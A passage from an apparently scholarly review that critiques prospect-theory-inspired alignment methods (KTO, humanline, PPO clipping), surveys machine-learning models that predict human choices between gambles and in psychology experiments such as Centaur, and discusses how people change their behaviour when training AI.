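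The S-shaped curve may help because it protects the model from careless labels, a reason that has little to do with how people feel about gains. An example influences training in proportion to the slope of the curve, which is steepest at the reference point. If β(r − z₀) is −5 for a response labelled good, that response has about 1/38 of the influence of one at the reference point. Such a response may simply have the wrong label. Christiano and colleagues had dealt with careless labels by assuming that raters answer at random 10% of the time. Direct preference optimization, in contrast, gives the most weight to pairs where the model's ranking most contradicts the rater's. Because KTO gives such examples little weight, it can also learn too little from correct labels that are hard to learn. Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore expect direct preference optimization to do better when the data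 contain few errors or contradictions.

The two methods can also treat disagreement between raters differently. Suppose 60% of raters prefer response A to response B, but the starting model gives A a probability of 10% and B 90%. With β = 1, the best policy under direct preference optimization raises A only to 14%, because it multiplies the original odds of one to nine by the raters' odds of three to two. KTO keeps pushing the model towards A, the majority's choice. That helps if the minority made mistakes, but it would be a disadvantage in the college-admissions example, where the minority had much more to gain.

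Ethayarajh and colleagues place KTO in a family they call human-aware losses, and prove that the family also includes direct preference optimization and PPO's clipped objective. They argue that these methods work partly because they reflect human biases. But the definition is broad, and requires a reference point and a value function that never decreases, not loss aversion. In their comparison, two methods in the family did better than two outside it, but the difference was statistically significant only for models with at least 13 billion parameters. The four methods differ in many other ways, so this is weak evidence that resembling human judgement caused the improvement.

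Other researchers have since extended KTO. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) adapts it to diffusion language models, and *MR-Align* (2025) builds on it to make reasoning models more factual.

### Why fresh responses might suit human perception

KTO leaves out probability weighting, on the grounds that people never see the full range of a language model's possible responses and their probabilities. Humanline, which shares two authors with KTO, restores it to explain a different puzzle.

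Developers can train a model offline, on a fixed set of responses, or online, on responses it generates during training. Direct preference optimization and KTO were designed for offline training, and PPO for online training. Online training usually gives better results, but it is slow because training has to pause while the model generates new responses for a reward model or a checking program to score.

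Liu and colleagues explain the advantage by way of perception. If the aim is to produce a model that people find useful, they argue, the training responses should appear about as often as people perceive the model to produce them. They prove that

difference in utility ≤ V · √(2 · KL(ω‖Q))

where ω is the perceived distribution of outcomes, Q is the distribution of outcomes in the training data, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, and V is the largest possible value of an outcome, ignoring its sign. If V is 1 and the divergence is 0.02, the utility calculated from the training data differs from what people perceive by at most 0.2.

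Q differs from ω only through the distortion in people's perception when the model generates its own training responses, but it can be much further from ω when the responses come from a weaker or stronger model. This would explain why online training does better.

The inequality is correct but gives only an upper limit. A small divergence guarantees a small difference in utility, but when the divergence is large, the difference could be small or large. Liu and colleagues did not measure how people perceive a model's responses, which they consider intractable with so many possible outputs. Instead, they assume that the curve has the same shape as the one for money.

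### The theorem about clipping

PPO limits how far a model can move in one update. For each token, it calculates the ratio q between the token's probability under the model in training and its probability under a slightly older version. It then maximises

min(q · A, clip(q, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where A measures how much better the response was than expected, and clip replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. With ε = 0.2, a token in a good response that had a probability of 10% earns no further credit once it reaches 12%. The inventors of PPO added clipping to keep training stable. GRPO, a simpler relative of PPO, uses the same rule and calculates A by comparing each response with others to the same prompt.

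Liu and colleagues connect this rule to human perception through rejection sampling, a way of drawing samples from one distribution and discarding some so that the rest follow another. In their version, the older model proposes tokens, and the program rejects a token if

q < M · B

where M is an upper limit on q, and B is a random number between 0 and 1. If every value of B is equally likely, a token whose ratio is a quarter of M survives 25% of the time, and the surviving tokens follow the new model's true probabilities. To imitate human perception, the program draws B from a beta distribution with parameters γ and 1, where γ comes from the weighting function. The same token then survives with probability 0.25^γ, or 44% if γ is 0.6.

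To reach the theorem, Liu and colleagues take two more steps. They add a second test, using the inverse of the ratio, so that the program also rejects tokens whose ratio is too high. They also allow the beta distributions to have any parameters. As both parameters grow in proportion, B varies less around its average, and in the limit the random threshold becomes fixed. The program then keeps a token only if q lies between two constants. If the constants are 1 − ε and 1 + ε, this is the range in PPO's clipped term, clip(q, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A, and tokens outside the range have no influence through that term either. PPO's full formula also contains the unclipped term q · A, so some of these tokens still affect training, such as a token in a bad response that has become much more probable. Liu and colleagues conclude that PPO's clipped term is a special case of sampling with a human bias.

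The theorem shows less than this description suggests. Clipping and the human curve belong to the same flexible family of rules, but clipping is not an instance of the human bias. In the derivation, human perception corresponds to a beta distribution whose first parameter is at most 1 and whose second is exactly 1. Clipping appears only when both parameters grow without limit, so no value of γ that describes human perception produces it.

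The step from the weighting function to the beta distribution also depends on the strong approximation that outcomes more extreme than the one in question have almost no total probability. That may be true of the best and worst responses, but for a gain in the middle of the range, about half of the probability of a gain lies above it. The derivation also treats every long response as rare, so it uses only the end of the curve where people overestimate small chances and drops the part where they underestimate large ones.

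### Two changes to training

The method is simple, and developers can use it without accepting the theory. It makes two changes to any training method that compares the current model with a reference model, such as direct preference optimization, KTO or GRPO.

The first is syncing. Offline methods usually compare the model with its starting version throughout training. Humanline regularly replaces that reference with a copy of the model from just before its latest update. Liu and colleagues reason that people judge a model by what they have come to expect of it, so the reference point should move as the model improves.

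The second is clipping each token's ratio before it enters the training formula, which the researchers did by keeping it between 0.22 and 4.48. A token that rises from 1% to 3% is unaffected, but one that rises from 1% to 10% has a ratio of 10, so it stops influencing the update. They call the clipping asymmetric because the two limits can be set separately, but in their main tests the limits were the same distance from 1 on a logarithmic scale. None of the uneven ranges they tried did better.

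They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to follow instructions. A reward model chose the better and worse responses, and GPT-4.1 compared the trained models' answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The table shows each trained model's win rate, corrected for answer length.

| Training method | Offline | Offline with humanline | Online | Online with humanline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | 17.4% | 22.2% | 22.5% | 22.8% |
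| Direct preference optimization | 18.1% | 24.8% | 25.0% | 26.8% |
| GRPO | 15.5% | 25.2% | 25.1% | 26.1% |

Online training had win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times higher than offline training, and humanline closed the gap with the same offline data. Without the correction for length, however, offline KTO with humanline still trailed the online version. Humanline raised its win rate only from 14.1% to 14.7%, while the online version reached 19.5%. A gap also remained for Gemma2-27B-Instruct, a larger model trained with direct preference optimization. With the correction, offline humanline scored 67% and online training 66%, but without it the figures were 61% and 74%.

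Offline GRPO with humanline was more than six times faster than online GRPO. Compared with ordinary offline training, it took about twice as long, because the reference model had to be copied, while online training took more than twelve times as long. The offline runs used existing responses, so a developer who had to generate and score them first would save less time.

Humanline's results also depended on the quality of the responses. When the researchers trained the 27-billion-parameter model on responses from a weaker source, humanline raised its score from 49% to 56%, still well below the 66% from online training. The method was also less effective on responses that the model initially gave a very low probability.

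For mathematics, they used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a much smaller model, with rewards for correct answers and proper formatting. Normally the model would generate new solutions at every step. Ordinary GRPO did significantly worse when the model instead generated 64 times as many solutions every 64 steps. With humanline on the same schedule, the model solved 59.3% of the problems in MATH500, the same as with new solutions at every step. The total number of solutions did not change, so any time saved would come from generating, scoring and training at the same time instead of waiting for each in turn.

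### Perception or ordinary optimization

The tests support the two changes more strongly than they support the psychological explanation. In the main experiments, one program supplied the training preferences and another judged the results, so no person chose between responses. Humanline could therefore have worked without making the model more useful to people.

Mathematics is an even harder case for the theory, because a solution is right or wrong regardless of how anyone perceives its probability. Liu and colleagues reply that the model still expresses its reasoning in language, a human abstraction. But the reward came from checking the answer and its format, which involves no perception of probability. The results fit more easily with the explanation that the method prevents unstable updates, which should help with mathematics and conversation alike.

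Syncing provided most of the improvement, though clipping was also necessary to close the gap completely. Without syncing, the humanline versions did about as badly as ordinary offline training. Syncing might work for a purely mathematical reason. In direct preference optimization, a pair of responses has less influence on training once the model has learned to tell them apart. If the reference model moves along with the model in training, the measured difference between the two responses stays small, so the pair keeps influencing training.

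The online and offline training runs also differed in more than where the responses came from. In the instruction-following experiments, the online versions replaced their reference model about every 32 steps, while the offline versions kept theirs fixed. Part of the original gap may therefore have come from the offline versions' outdated reference model, which syncing directly fixes. How the reference changes also matters. Another method, which copies the model after an update and much less often, gave worse results. Copying at every step made the small mathematics model collapse, and it needed 12 to 24 steps between copies.

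Two other results fit poorly with the perceptual explanation. The version of humanline that samples with random thresholds is closer to the human curve than fixed clipping is, but it performed no better. If people distort a model's true probabilities, correcting for the distortion should also improve online training. Adding humanline to online training raised win rates by only 0.3 to 1.9 percentage points, and the margin of error on such scores was about 1.3 points. Liu and colleagues had expected a smaller gain in online training because fresh responses are already close to what people perceive, but the distortion should also have its clearest effect there, since the responses come from the model being trained.

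Other researchers have explained the advantage of online training without referring to human perception. Yuda Song and colleagues attribute it to better coverage, because a model that generates its own responses gets feedback on the kinds of mistakes it makes, which a fixed dataset may not contain. Yunhao Tang and colleagues emphasise the difference between learning to generate good responses and learning to tell good ones from bad. Gokul Swamy and colleagues argue that online training has a simpler set of policies to search. Liu and colleagues regard these accounts as complementary to their own, which is possible, but their experiments do not show that perception explains anything the other accounts do not.

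The money curve may not apply to text, but *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* (Tong, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to expect similar distortions outside gambling. The same model fits how people price lotteries, choose between risky options and estimate the percentage of dots of a certain colour. In this model, the brain represents probabilities near 0 and 1 more precisely than those in the middle, then combines this noisy information with expectations based on experience.

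In a new experiment with dots, Tong and colleagues mostly showed people percentages from two ranges. The participants' expectations shifted to match, while the pattern of precision stayed the same. If this account is right, people may distort probabilities when they judge text, but the size and shape of the distortion would depend on the models they had used. A single curve taken from gambling studies would then be unreliable. Also, people in these experiments saw the dots or the odds, whereas somebody reading a chatbot's answer sees no probabilities.

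Ethayarajh and colleagues write that the value function for money is "almost certainly different" from how people judge text. Liu and colleagues say nothing guarantees that prospect theory extends to language models, and they describe humanline's success as an empirical regularity.

A better test would measure how often people think a model gives certain kinds of answers, fit a weighting curve to their estimates, and train one version of the model with that curve. Other versions would use no distortion or the opposite distortion, with the same syncing and equally strict clipping. If people preferred the version trained with the fitted curve, that would support the theory. If all the versions did equally well, the improvement would have come from the more stable training.

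### The reported use in GLM-5

*AI Works Better When It’s a Little Bit Human*, an article from Chicago Booth, the business school where Ethayarajh works, reports his remark that GLM-5, a Chinese coding model, used a combination of online and humanline training. The developers' report, *GLM-5* (2026), from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, describes something similar. The model generates responses while training continues, to avoid leaving computers idle, so many responses come from slightly older versions of the model. The program compares each token's probability under the current model with its probability when it was generated, and ignores the token if the ratio falls outside a set range.

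The developers give a different reason for doing so, which is that the limits prevent instability when the two versions diverge too far. They compare their method to IcePop, an earlier technique for handling mismatches between the software that generates text and the software that trains the model. Their explanation does not mention humanline or human perception. In another stage of training, they use IcePop itself to discard tokens whose probabilities differ by more than a factor of two between the generation and training software. That mismatch is a technical fault that would need correcting even if people perceived every probability accurately.

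## Machine-learning models that predict and explain human choices

Psychologists developed many of the classic theories of choice, including prospect theory, from gambles that exposed clear departures from rationality. Such a theory can explain those cases well and still predict ordinary choices badly. Since 2015, researchers have tested whether machine learning predicts better, mostly on the problem of predicting what share of people will choose each of two gambles. The problem is narrow, but it has large public datasets and almost 300 years of theory to compare against.

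Researchers usually score the predictions by their mean squared error. If 70% of people choose a gamble and a model predicts 80%, the squared error is 0.1², or 0.01. An average of 0.01 means predictions typically miss by about 10 percentage points.

### Ninety pairs of gambles

In 2015, a public competition gave entrants 90 pairs of gambles and the share of people who chose each gamble. Entrants then had to predict these shares for new pairs. According to Ho and Griffiths, models built by psychologists and economists tended to beat standard machine-learning methods.

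The best entries were versions of a psychological model called BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools). It assumes that people respond to a gamble's average payoff and also imagine some of its possible outcomes, sometimes in a biased way. Suppose one option pays $27 for certain, and the other pays $25 with a probability of 90% or $92 with a probability of 10%. The second option pays $31.70 on average. But someone who imagines three outcomes has a 73% chance of imagining $25 every time, and then the certain $27 looks better. In prospect theory, the second option becomes more attractive instead, because with γ = 0.6 people weight the 10% chance of winning $92 as if it were 19%.

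Machine-learning models had only 90 examples to learn from, each a pair of gambles described by eleven numbers, and with so few, many patterns fit the data by accident. Noti, Levi and colleagues (2016), in *Behavior-Based Machine-Learning*, reduced this problem by using psychological theories to choose the inputs. Their program reproduced the 14 known biases that the competition covered and predicted better than all the other learning-based entries.

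### Ten thousand pairs of gambles

Joshua Peterson and colleagues repeated the contest on a much larger scale in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021). They analysed choices between 9,831 pairs of gambles, each of which about 16 people had faced. They also found a way to test each theory in its best possible form. Prospect theory, for example, makes the chance of choosing a gamble proportional to

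e^(Σ π(pᵢ) · u(xᵢ))

where xᵢ is a possible payoff, pᵢ its probability, u the value function and π the probability-weighting function. This is Luce's rule, with the gamble's subjective value as its reward. A psychologist would normally pick a formula for u and π and fit a few parameters. Peterson's team let neural networks find the two curves, so the computer could try almost any shape. Another network had no theory to follow and could use all the information about both gambles at once.

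| Model | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory with learned curves | 0.0204 | 14 points |
| Unconstrained neural network | 0.0113 | 11 points |
| Mixture of classic theories | 0.0113 | 11 points |

When trained on all the data, the unconstrained network predicted choices better than every existing psychological theory. The mixture of theories predicted equally well and, as Ho and Griffiths point out, needed far fewer examples to become highly accurate.

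The first row also helps explain people's choices. The computer had searched for the best curves, so a poor choice of formula cannot account for the gap between 0.0204 and 0.0113. Some assumption of the theory itself must be wrong for these gambles. Reichman, Peterson and Griffiths, in *Machine Learning for Modeling Human Decisions* (2024), report that prospect theory can match the unconstrained network if loss aversion and probability weighting can vary with context. A person may therefore weigh a 10% chance differently depending on what else is on offer, which is another reason to doubt humanline's single weighting curve.

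### A theory inside a learning algorithm

A second competition, in 2018, provided 210 problems for training and 60 new ones for testing. Entrants had to submit their programs before seeing the test problems. *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2025) describes the winner, BEAST-GB. It uses gradient boosting, a method that adds up many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Its inputs include the payoffs and probabilities, BEAST's own prediction, and features based on BEAST's assumptions, such as how often one gamble would pay more than the other.

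Plonsky and colleagues measure how much of the predictable variation a model captures:

completeness = (error of guessing − error of model) / (error of guessing − error of a perfect model)

Even a perfect model would have some error, because each observed share comes from a limited number of people. Completeness measures how far a model reduces error from the level of guessing toward that minimum. If guessing has an error of 0.05 and a perfect model 0.01, a model with an error of 0.02 is 75% complete. BEAST-GB was 92.6% complete in the competition, and removing BEAST's prediction from the inputs more than doubled its error. In a separate test on simple gambles without feedback, the program was 90% complete with BEAST's prediction among its inputs and only 67% complete with prospect theory's prediction instead.

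The algorithm that won this competition was generic, but its most useful input came from a psychological model, and 19 of the 20 entries used behavioural theory in some way. Ho and Griffiths' summary, that relatively generic machine learning outperformed psychological theories, is therefore incomplete.

Plonsky and colleagues then tried BEAST-GB on Peterson's data, to find out whether the theory still helped when examples were plentiful.

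| Model | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Unconstrained neural network | 0.0113 |
| BEAST-GB | 0.00842 |
| BEAST-GB without BEAST's prediction | 0.00856 |
| BEAST-GB without the psychological features | 0.00877 |
| BEAST-GB without either | 0.00915 |

After training on only 176 problems, BEAST-GB had an error of 0.0111, slightly lower than that of the neural network trained on about 9,000. The theory can replace thousands of examples when data are scarce, but it matters much less when all the data are used. Removing the psychological features still makes the predictions significantly worse, as Plonsky and colleagues emphasise, but even without those features and BEAST's prediction, the program keeps about three quarters of its advantage over the network. The remaining inputs aren't free of theory, since they include simple features such as the difference in average payoff. Still, much of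 the advantage may come from a learning algorithm that suits this kind of data.

A third dataset combined 15 experiments with simpler gambles. Here BEAST alone was only 36% complete, while a version of prospect theory reached 93.8%. BEAST ranked the problems roughly in the right order but gave too much weight to average payoffs. The decision trees in BEAST-GB corrected this, raising completeness to 94.8%. Each theory predicted well on one collection of gambles and poorly on another, so predicting one dataset best is weak evidence that a theory correctly describes the mental process behind people's choices.

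BEAST-GB also did well when trained on 14 of these experiments and tested on the fifteenth, with a completeness of 85.3%. For gambles that had appeared in more than one experiment, its error was 10% lower than the error from using people's choices between the same gambles in the other experiments as the prediction. This is partly because each experiment's results contain sampling noise, which a model trained on many problems averages out.

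A program that predicts choices accurately may not explain them. Removing an input shows what the program relies on, but people may rely on something else that is correlated with it. It also isn't always practical to turn an accurate program into a readable rule. Reichman and colleagues give the example of predicting whether someone will buy a car from features such as whether it is electric or white. A computer can quickly find feature weights that fit the choices, if such weights exist. A psychologist might prefer a simple list in which each feature either counts or does not, but finding one is NP-hard, which means that no known method is efficient in every case. This worst-case result doesn't rule out readable explanations of human choice, but it does mean that a good predictor won't always lead to one.

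### Asking a language model for reasons

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, tried to get predictions and explanations from the same model. They took a language model with 7 billion parameters, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, and asked it to reason step by step about a pair of gambles before estimating what share of people would choose each. For each problem, it wrote 12 responses. The reward for a response was

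1 − |predicted share − actual share|

If 71% of people chose the second gamble and a response predicted 60%, the reward was 0.89, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. Training then made responses with above-average rewards more likely. The program did not score the reasoning, so the model could use any explanation that led to a good prediction.

Training reduced the mean squared error on new problems from 0.0694 to 0.0148, or from a typical miss of 26 points to one of 12. Two versions that the researchers trained to give only the numbers had errors of 0.0144 and 0.0155, which were not significantly different. So the reasoning did not make the predictions more accurate than direct training did, and generating it required much more computing. (These errors aren't directly comparable with Peterson's, because the two studies used different selections of problems.)

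The researchers used GPT-4.1 to label the psychological ideas in the reasoning. The two most common, calculating average payoffs and risk aversion, each accounted for roughly a third of the steps. Loss aversion and a preference for certainty appeared less often. Zhu and colleagues therefore suggest that theorists, after decades of cataloguing biases, should pay more attention to rational accounts of choice.

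The researchers also tested whether the reasoning affected the model's predictions. When they gave the untrained model the trained model's reasoning, its error fell from 0.0694 to 0.0212. When they gave the trained model the untrained model's reasoning, its error rose from 0.0148 to 0.0695. The reasoning clearly influences the prediction. However, they removed only the final numbers from it, and it often still stated which gamble people would prefer, so the model may have copied that conclusion without using the explanation.

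In any case, the cause of the model's prediction need not be the cause of people's choices. The best evidence on this comes from three further tests in which the researchers replaced the human data with artificial choices, so that they knew the true cause:

- When the artificial choosers always took the gamble with the higher average payoff, the reasoning focused on average payoffs. But risk aversion was still the second most common idea, although these choosers had none.
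- When they simply tended to prefer the gamble with fewer possible outcomes, the model learned to predict this well, with an average reward near 0.97. Aversion to complexity rose from about sixteenth to about sixth place among the ideas in its reasoning, although it was the only cause.
- When the shares were random, the model always predicted 50%, and its reasoning turned into gibberish.

The reasoning therefore depends on the data, but it also includes familiar ideas that had no role in producing the choices. Zhu and colleagues think this may be partly because the instructions still described the task as predicting people. A psychologist reading the reasoning in the second test would have found several plausible explanations ranked above the true one.

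Twenty volunteers, mostly graduate students and academics, preferred the trained model's reasoning to the untrained model's 61.5% of the time. This shows that the trained model's reasoning seemed more reasonable to them, but many wrong explanations also seem reasonable. Because the model's original training data included writing about psychology, its agreement with known theories is not independent support for them. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained before prospect theory existed would probably not have discovered it this way.

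The reasoning is still useful as a source of hypotheses. For example, if it attributes people's choices to a preference for certainty, an experimenter can change a certain $27 to a 99% chance of $27 for one group, and an 80% chance to a 79% chance for another. If people do prefer certainty, choices should shift more in the first group. Only a test of this kind could show that the proposed cause affects people.

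### One model for 160 experiments

The models above deal only with gambles. Binz, Akata and colleagues, in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), built Centaur to predict choices in any experiment that can be written as text. Their dataset, Psych-101, covers many tasks, including memory tasks, slot-machine games and weather forecasting from cards. Each example contains the instructions and everything one participant did, with the choices marked. The researchers added small trainable parts to Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They trained these parts to predict only the marked choices and left the original model unchanged.

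They then compared Centaur with plain Llama and with psychological models designed for the particular tasks. The table shows each model's score as the probability it typically gave to the choice a person made.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Slot-machine game with a third option | 66% | 54% | 38% |
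| Logical reasoning, a new type of task | 19% | 15% | – |

Centaur did better than the psychological models in all but one of the experiments where the researchers had a model to compare. But Binz and colleagues fitted each psychological model with a single set of parameters for all participants, whereas Centaur could use a participant's earlier choices to adapt its predictions to that person. Some of its advantage may therefore come from individual habits, which the psychological models could also have captured if the researchers had fitted them to each person's earlier choices.

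Centaur's uncertainty also predicted how long people took to answer better than the uncertainty of Llama or the psychological models did. Its internal activity matched brain scans more closely than Llama's did, although it had learned only from choices.

### Shortcuts and simulated people

Several critics argue that Centaur can predict choices without understanding the tasks. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* raises this possibility in its title. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking* reports on a January 2026 study in *National Science Open* which argues that Centaur learned statistical patterns in its training data instead of responding to what the questions mean.

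Somebody who has pressed the left button nine times in a row will probably press it again. A program can use this pattern without using the instructions, and the pattern will also help in many experiments outside its training data. Centaur's success with new tasks therefore only partly answers the criticism. A stricter test would change the instructions while keeping the earlier choices the same, because a person would respond to the change and a program that only continues patterns would not.

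A related problem appears when Centaur has to generate a series of choices by itself. A program that always predicts a repeat of the last choice can be right most of the time about a person with fixed habits, but if it has to generate the choices, it will press the same button forever. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind (2025)* compared prediction and generation on three tasks and found that Centaur predicted well but that its generated behaviour differed systematically from people's. Binz and colleagues had also run such simulations on three tasks, with better results. In one slot-machine game, Centaur scored an average of 54.1 points and people scored 52.8, although similar averages can come from quite different series of choices.

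*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 language models on economic games, personality surveys and other tasks. Centaur came second at reproducing the distribution of answers across a population, but only eighteenth at predicting individuals. A model that matches the distribution can predict individuals worse than one that doesn't. Suppose people answer 40, 50 or 60 equally often, and nothing about them reveals which they will pick. A model that always predicts 50 misses by 6.7 on average, while a model that draws its answers from the true distribution misses by 8.9. General-purpose models tended to vary their answers too little, like the model that always predicts 50. The leading ones reproduced only 53% to 70% of the standard deviation of human answers, compared with 93% for Centaur.

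Huang and colleagues also trained two language models on a broader set of behavioural data. The models' scores improved by 46% to 63% for populations but only by 4% to 12% for individuals. Such models may therefore become useful for learning how a population's tastes vary sooner than for predicting what a particular user will choose.

### Whether Centaur explains anything

Other critics accept that Centaur predicts well but deny that this makes it a theory. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argues that it leads towards a unified model of behaviour "sans cognition", and so away from a unified theory of the mind. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether reproducing people's behaviour shows that a model shares their mental mechanisms. *Centaur: A model without a theory* values the dataset but, as its title suggests, objects to calling the model a theory.

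The published paper is more cautious than its critics sometimes imply. Binz and colleagues call translating Centaur into a unified theory the next step for research, and so concede that they do not yet have one. Pirolli notes that an earlier version, from 2024, called Centaur the first true unified model of human cognition. *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*, an announcement from Helmholtz Munich, which developed Centaur, still credits the model with combining explanation and prediction.

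The best argument for Centaur's explanatory value is a case study in the original paper. In an earlier experiment, people had chosen between two products after seeing whether each of four experts recommended them. The experts were right 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the time. Binz and colleagues first used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to generate an explanation of the choices. Its explanation was that people count the recommendations and consult the best expert only to break a tie. They turned this into a formula, which fitted the data better than the three strategies in the original study but worse than Centaur.

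They then looked at the choices that Centaur had predicted well and the formula had not. In all of them, people had chosen the product with fewer recommendations because a better expert favoured it. The researchers therefore replaced the strict rule with a weighted average:

score = σ × (score that favours the best experts) + (1 − σ) × (number of recommendations)

The first score gives the four experts weights of 1, ½, ¼ and ⅛. Suppose the first and fourth experts recommend product A, and the second, third and fourth recommend product B. A's first score is 1.125 and B's is 0.875, but B has three recommendations to A's two. The formula predicts that a person will lean towards A if σ is above 0.8 and towards B if it is below.

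On a standard measure of fit that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better, the score fell from 181.7 for the strict rule to 71.7 for the weighted average. Centaur scored 72.5. The weighted average is a short formula that anyone can read, and an experimenter can test it by changing one expert's recommendation. Here a predictive model did help to produce a candidate explanation, by showing the researchers which of the formula's failures were worth studying. (The method, scientific regret minimization, has nothing to do with the regret model of clips. Mayank Agrawal and colleagues had earlier used it on some ten million judgements about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash.)

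But the researchers found the weighted average by inspecting some of the choices they then used to measure its fit, and they did not collect new choices to test it. They also did the last step, turning the pattern into a formula, themselves.

Later work has automated more of this process. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science (2026)* used AI agents to develop theories from choices that Centaur generated in 50 experiments, each with 25 simulated participants. It tested the theories on ten experiments with real people and concluded that such theories can generalise to humans. This counters the claim that Centaur is useless for building theories. It doesn't establish whether Centaur makes choices the way people do, but Centaur can help build theories without doing so if its simulated choices are realistic enough.

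*Toward an automated science of the mind (2026)* goes further and proposes simulating particular kinds of people, such as a 30-year-old with strong obsessive-compulsive traits. Each such simulation would need its own tests against real participants. Binz and colleagues acknowledge that their original data included little information about individual differences and came mostly from Western, educated and relatively wealthy populations.

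### What people reward, in plain words

Developers of chat assistants can also predict people's choices better than they can explain them. A reward model predicts which response a rater will choose, but nobody can read the rater's reasons from its millions or billions of parameters. Two methods summarise such choices in ordinary language.

Arduin Findeis and colleagues presented the first in *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024). In constitutional AI, a language model judges responses by a written list of principles. Findeis's team did the reverse and inferred the principles from the judgements. A language model compares pairs of responses and suggests rules that could explain the rater's choices, such as preferring the more concise response. The program groups similar rules, tests how well each one predicts the choices, and keeps a short list of the best. To check the list, the researchers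 give it to a language model and count how often its choices match the raters'.

The second method, from *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025) by Rajiv Movva and colleagues, starts with a sparse autoencoder rather than with rules that a language model considers plausible. This neural network describes each pair of responses by a few features in which they differ. A language model then puts the features into words, and a regression estimates how each one affects the raters' choices. Across seven datasets, a small number of features accounted for most of what an ordinary reward model could predict. The features also revealed differences between groups. For example, Reddit users liked jokes and informality, while the paid raters in two other datasets disliked them.

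Both methods find lists of rules that fit the choices, but several lists may fit equally well. To find out whether raters care about length or accuracy, for example, a researcher still has to vary them one at a time, as Tom Hosking and colleagues did with assertiveness.

A readable summary can be useful even before anyone has established the cause, because a developer can decide whether to reward what it describes. Movva and colleagues found that users of LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots, tended to vote against responses that refused a request, even when the other response was toxic. They reversed the labels on the harmful examples and trained a model on the corrected data. The model became much safer without getting worse at other tasks. The improvement came from identifying the users' dislike of refusals and deciding not to follow it. A more accurate reward model would not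 have helped, as with the thumbs-up ratings for GPT-4o.

The choice models from the gambling competitions have had a more limited role in training AI. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries (2025)* used BEAST to label 20,000 artificial choices and trained language models on them before showing them real human choices between gambles described in words. BEAST-GB also has BEAST's predictions among its inputs. In both cases, a psychological theory helps train an AI system to predict people's choices. Doing what people want would require a further step, because a system that correctly predicts that someone will overvalue a small chance of a large prize still has to decide whether to offer them the gamble.

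## When people change as the machine learns from them

People may choose differently because a machine is learning from them. They may also have no preference until someone asks for one, or want something different after using the machine. Current choice models differ on how preferences lead to choices, but nearly all treat the preferences as already formed and fixed.

### Choosing while a machine watches

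In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects it. If the offer is rejected, neither player gets anything. Somebody who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers of less than about 30% of the total.

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, used this game at Washington University in St. Louis to test whether people choose differently when they think they are training an AI. Each participant responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10, half from an AI and half from other people. The researchers then picked one round at random and paid 5% of what the participant had earned in it, so rejecting an unfair offer of $3 or less cost at most 15 cents.

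In the first experiment, the researchers told 110 people that their choices would train an AI they would face in a later session. The other 103 heard nothing about training. People in the training group rejected more of the unfair offers, but the two groups responded similarly to offers of $4 or more.

The training group might have wanted better offers later, so the second experiment had 127 people train an AI for themselves and 107 train one that only other people would face, with 101 in a control group. Both training groups rejected more unfair offers than the control group did, and they did not differ significantly from each other. Self-interest in the next session can't explain the rejections by people training an AI for others, though Treiman and colleagues mention that participants may have expected others to return the favour. Some of the effect may also come from feeling watched,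 because the training groups saw a picture of a webcam in every round and the control group did not.

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) extended this work to five studies, each with roughly 200 to 300 people, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. WashU reports that the change persisted after the researchers told participants that their decisions no longer trained an AI, so a developer can't recover people's ordinary choices just by announcing that the training is over. Habit is one possible reason, since participants had just spent many rounds turning down low offers.

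Suppose somebody normally accepts a $3 offer 60% of the time, but only 40% of the time when training an AI. The Bradley–Terry model puts the reward for accepting 0.4 points above the reward for rejecting in the first case and 0.4 points below it in the second. A developer whose program predicts which offers people will take needs the first estimate, while one whose program should make offers people consider fair may do better with the second.

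The people who demonstrated which coloured tiles were safe also changed their behaviour, but they did so to make a given set of rewards easier to see. In the ultimatum game, people seem to have expressed how they would like a machine to behave rather than what they would accept for themselves. The usual choice models have no term for the difference between the two.

### Answers without a settled preference

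In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to the same survey questions at different times were only weakly related on several issues. Many of them apparently had no opinion but gave an answer anyway. Later research found that people often form a preference when someone asks for it. For example, they may choose A over B but rate B higher, or respond differently to a "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate".

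Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for the same behaviour in data for training and testing chatbots. In PRISM, the collection of ratings from 75 countries, they found 44 cases in which one person's scores for identical responses to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person scored the same chatbot reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

The researchers attributed 25 of the 44 cases to content that gives nobody a reason to prefer anything, and 14 others to questions that can sensibly be judged in more than one way. For instance, one person gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54, and a reader can see that answer as balanced or as evasive. These proportions apply only to cases that the researchers had selected for being inconsistent. Among all 683 pairs of very similar items rated by the same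 person, 20% had ratings that differed by 15 points or more.

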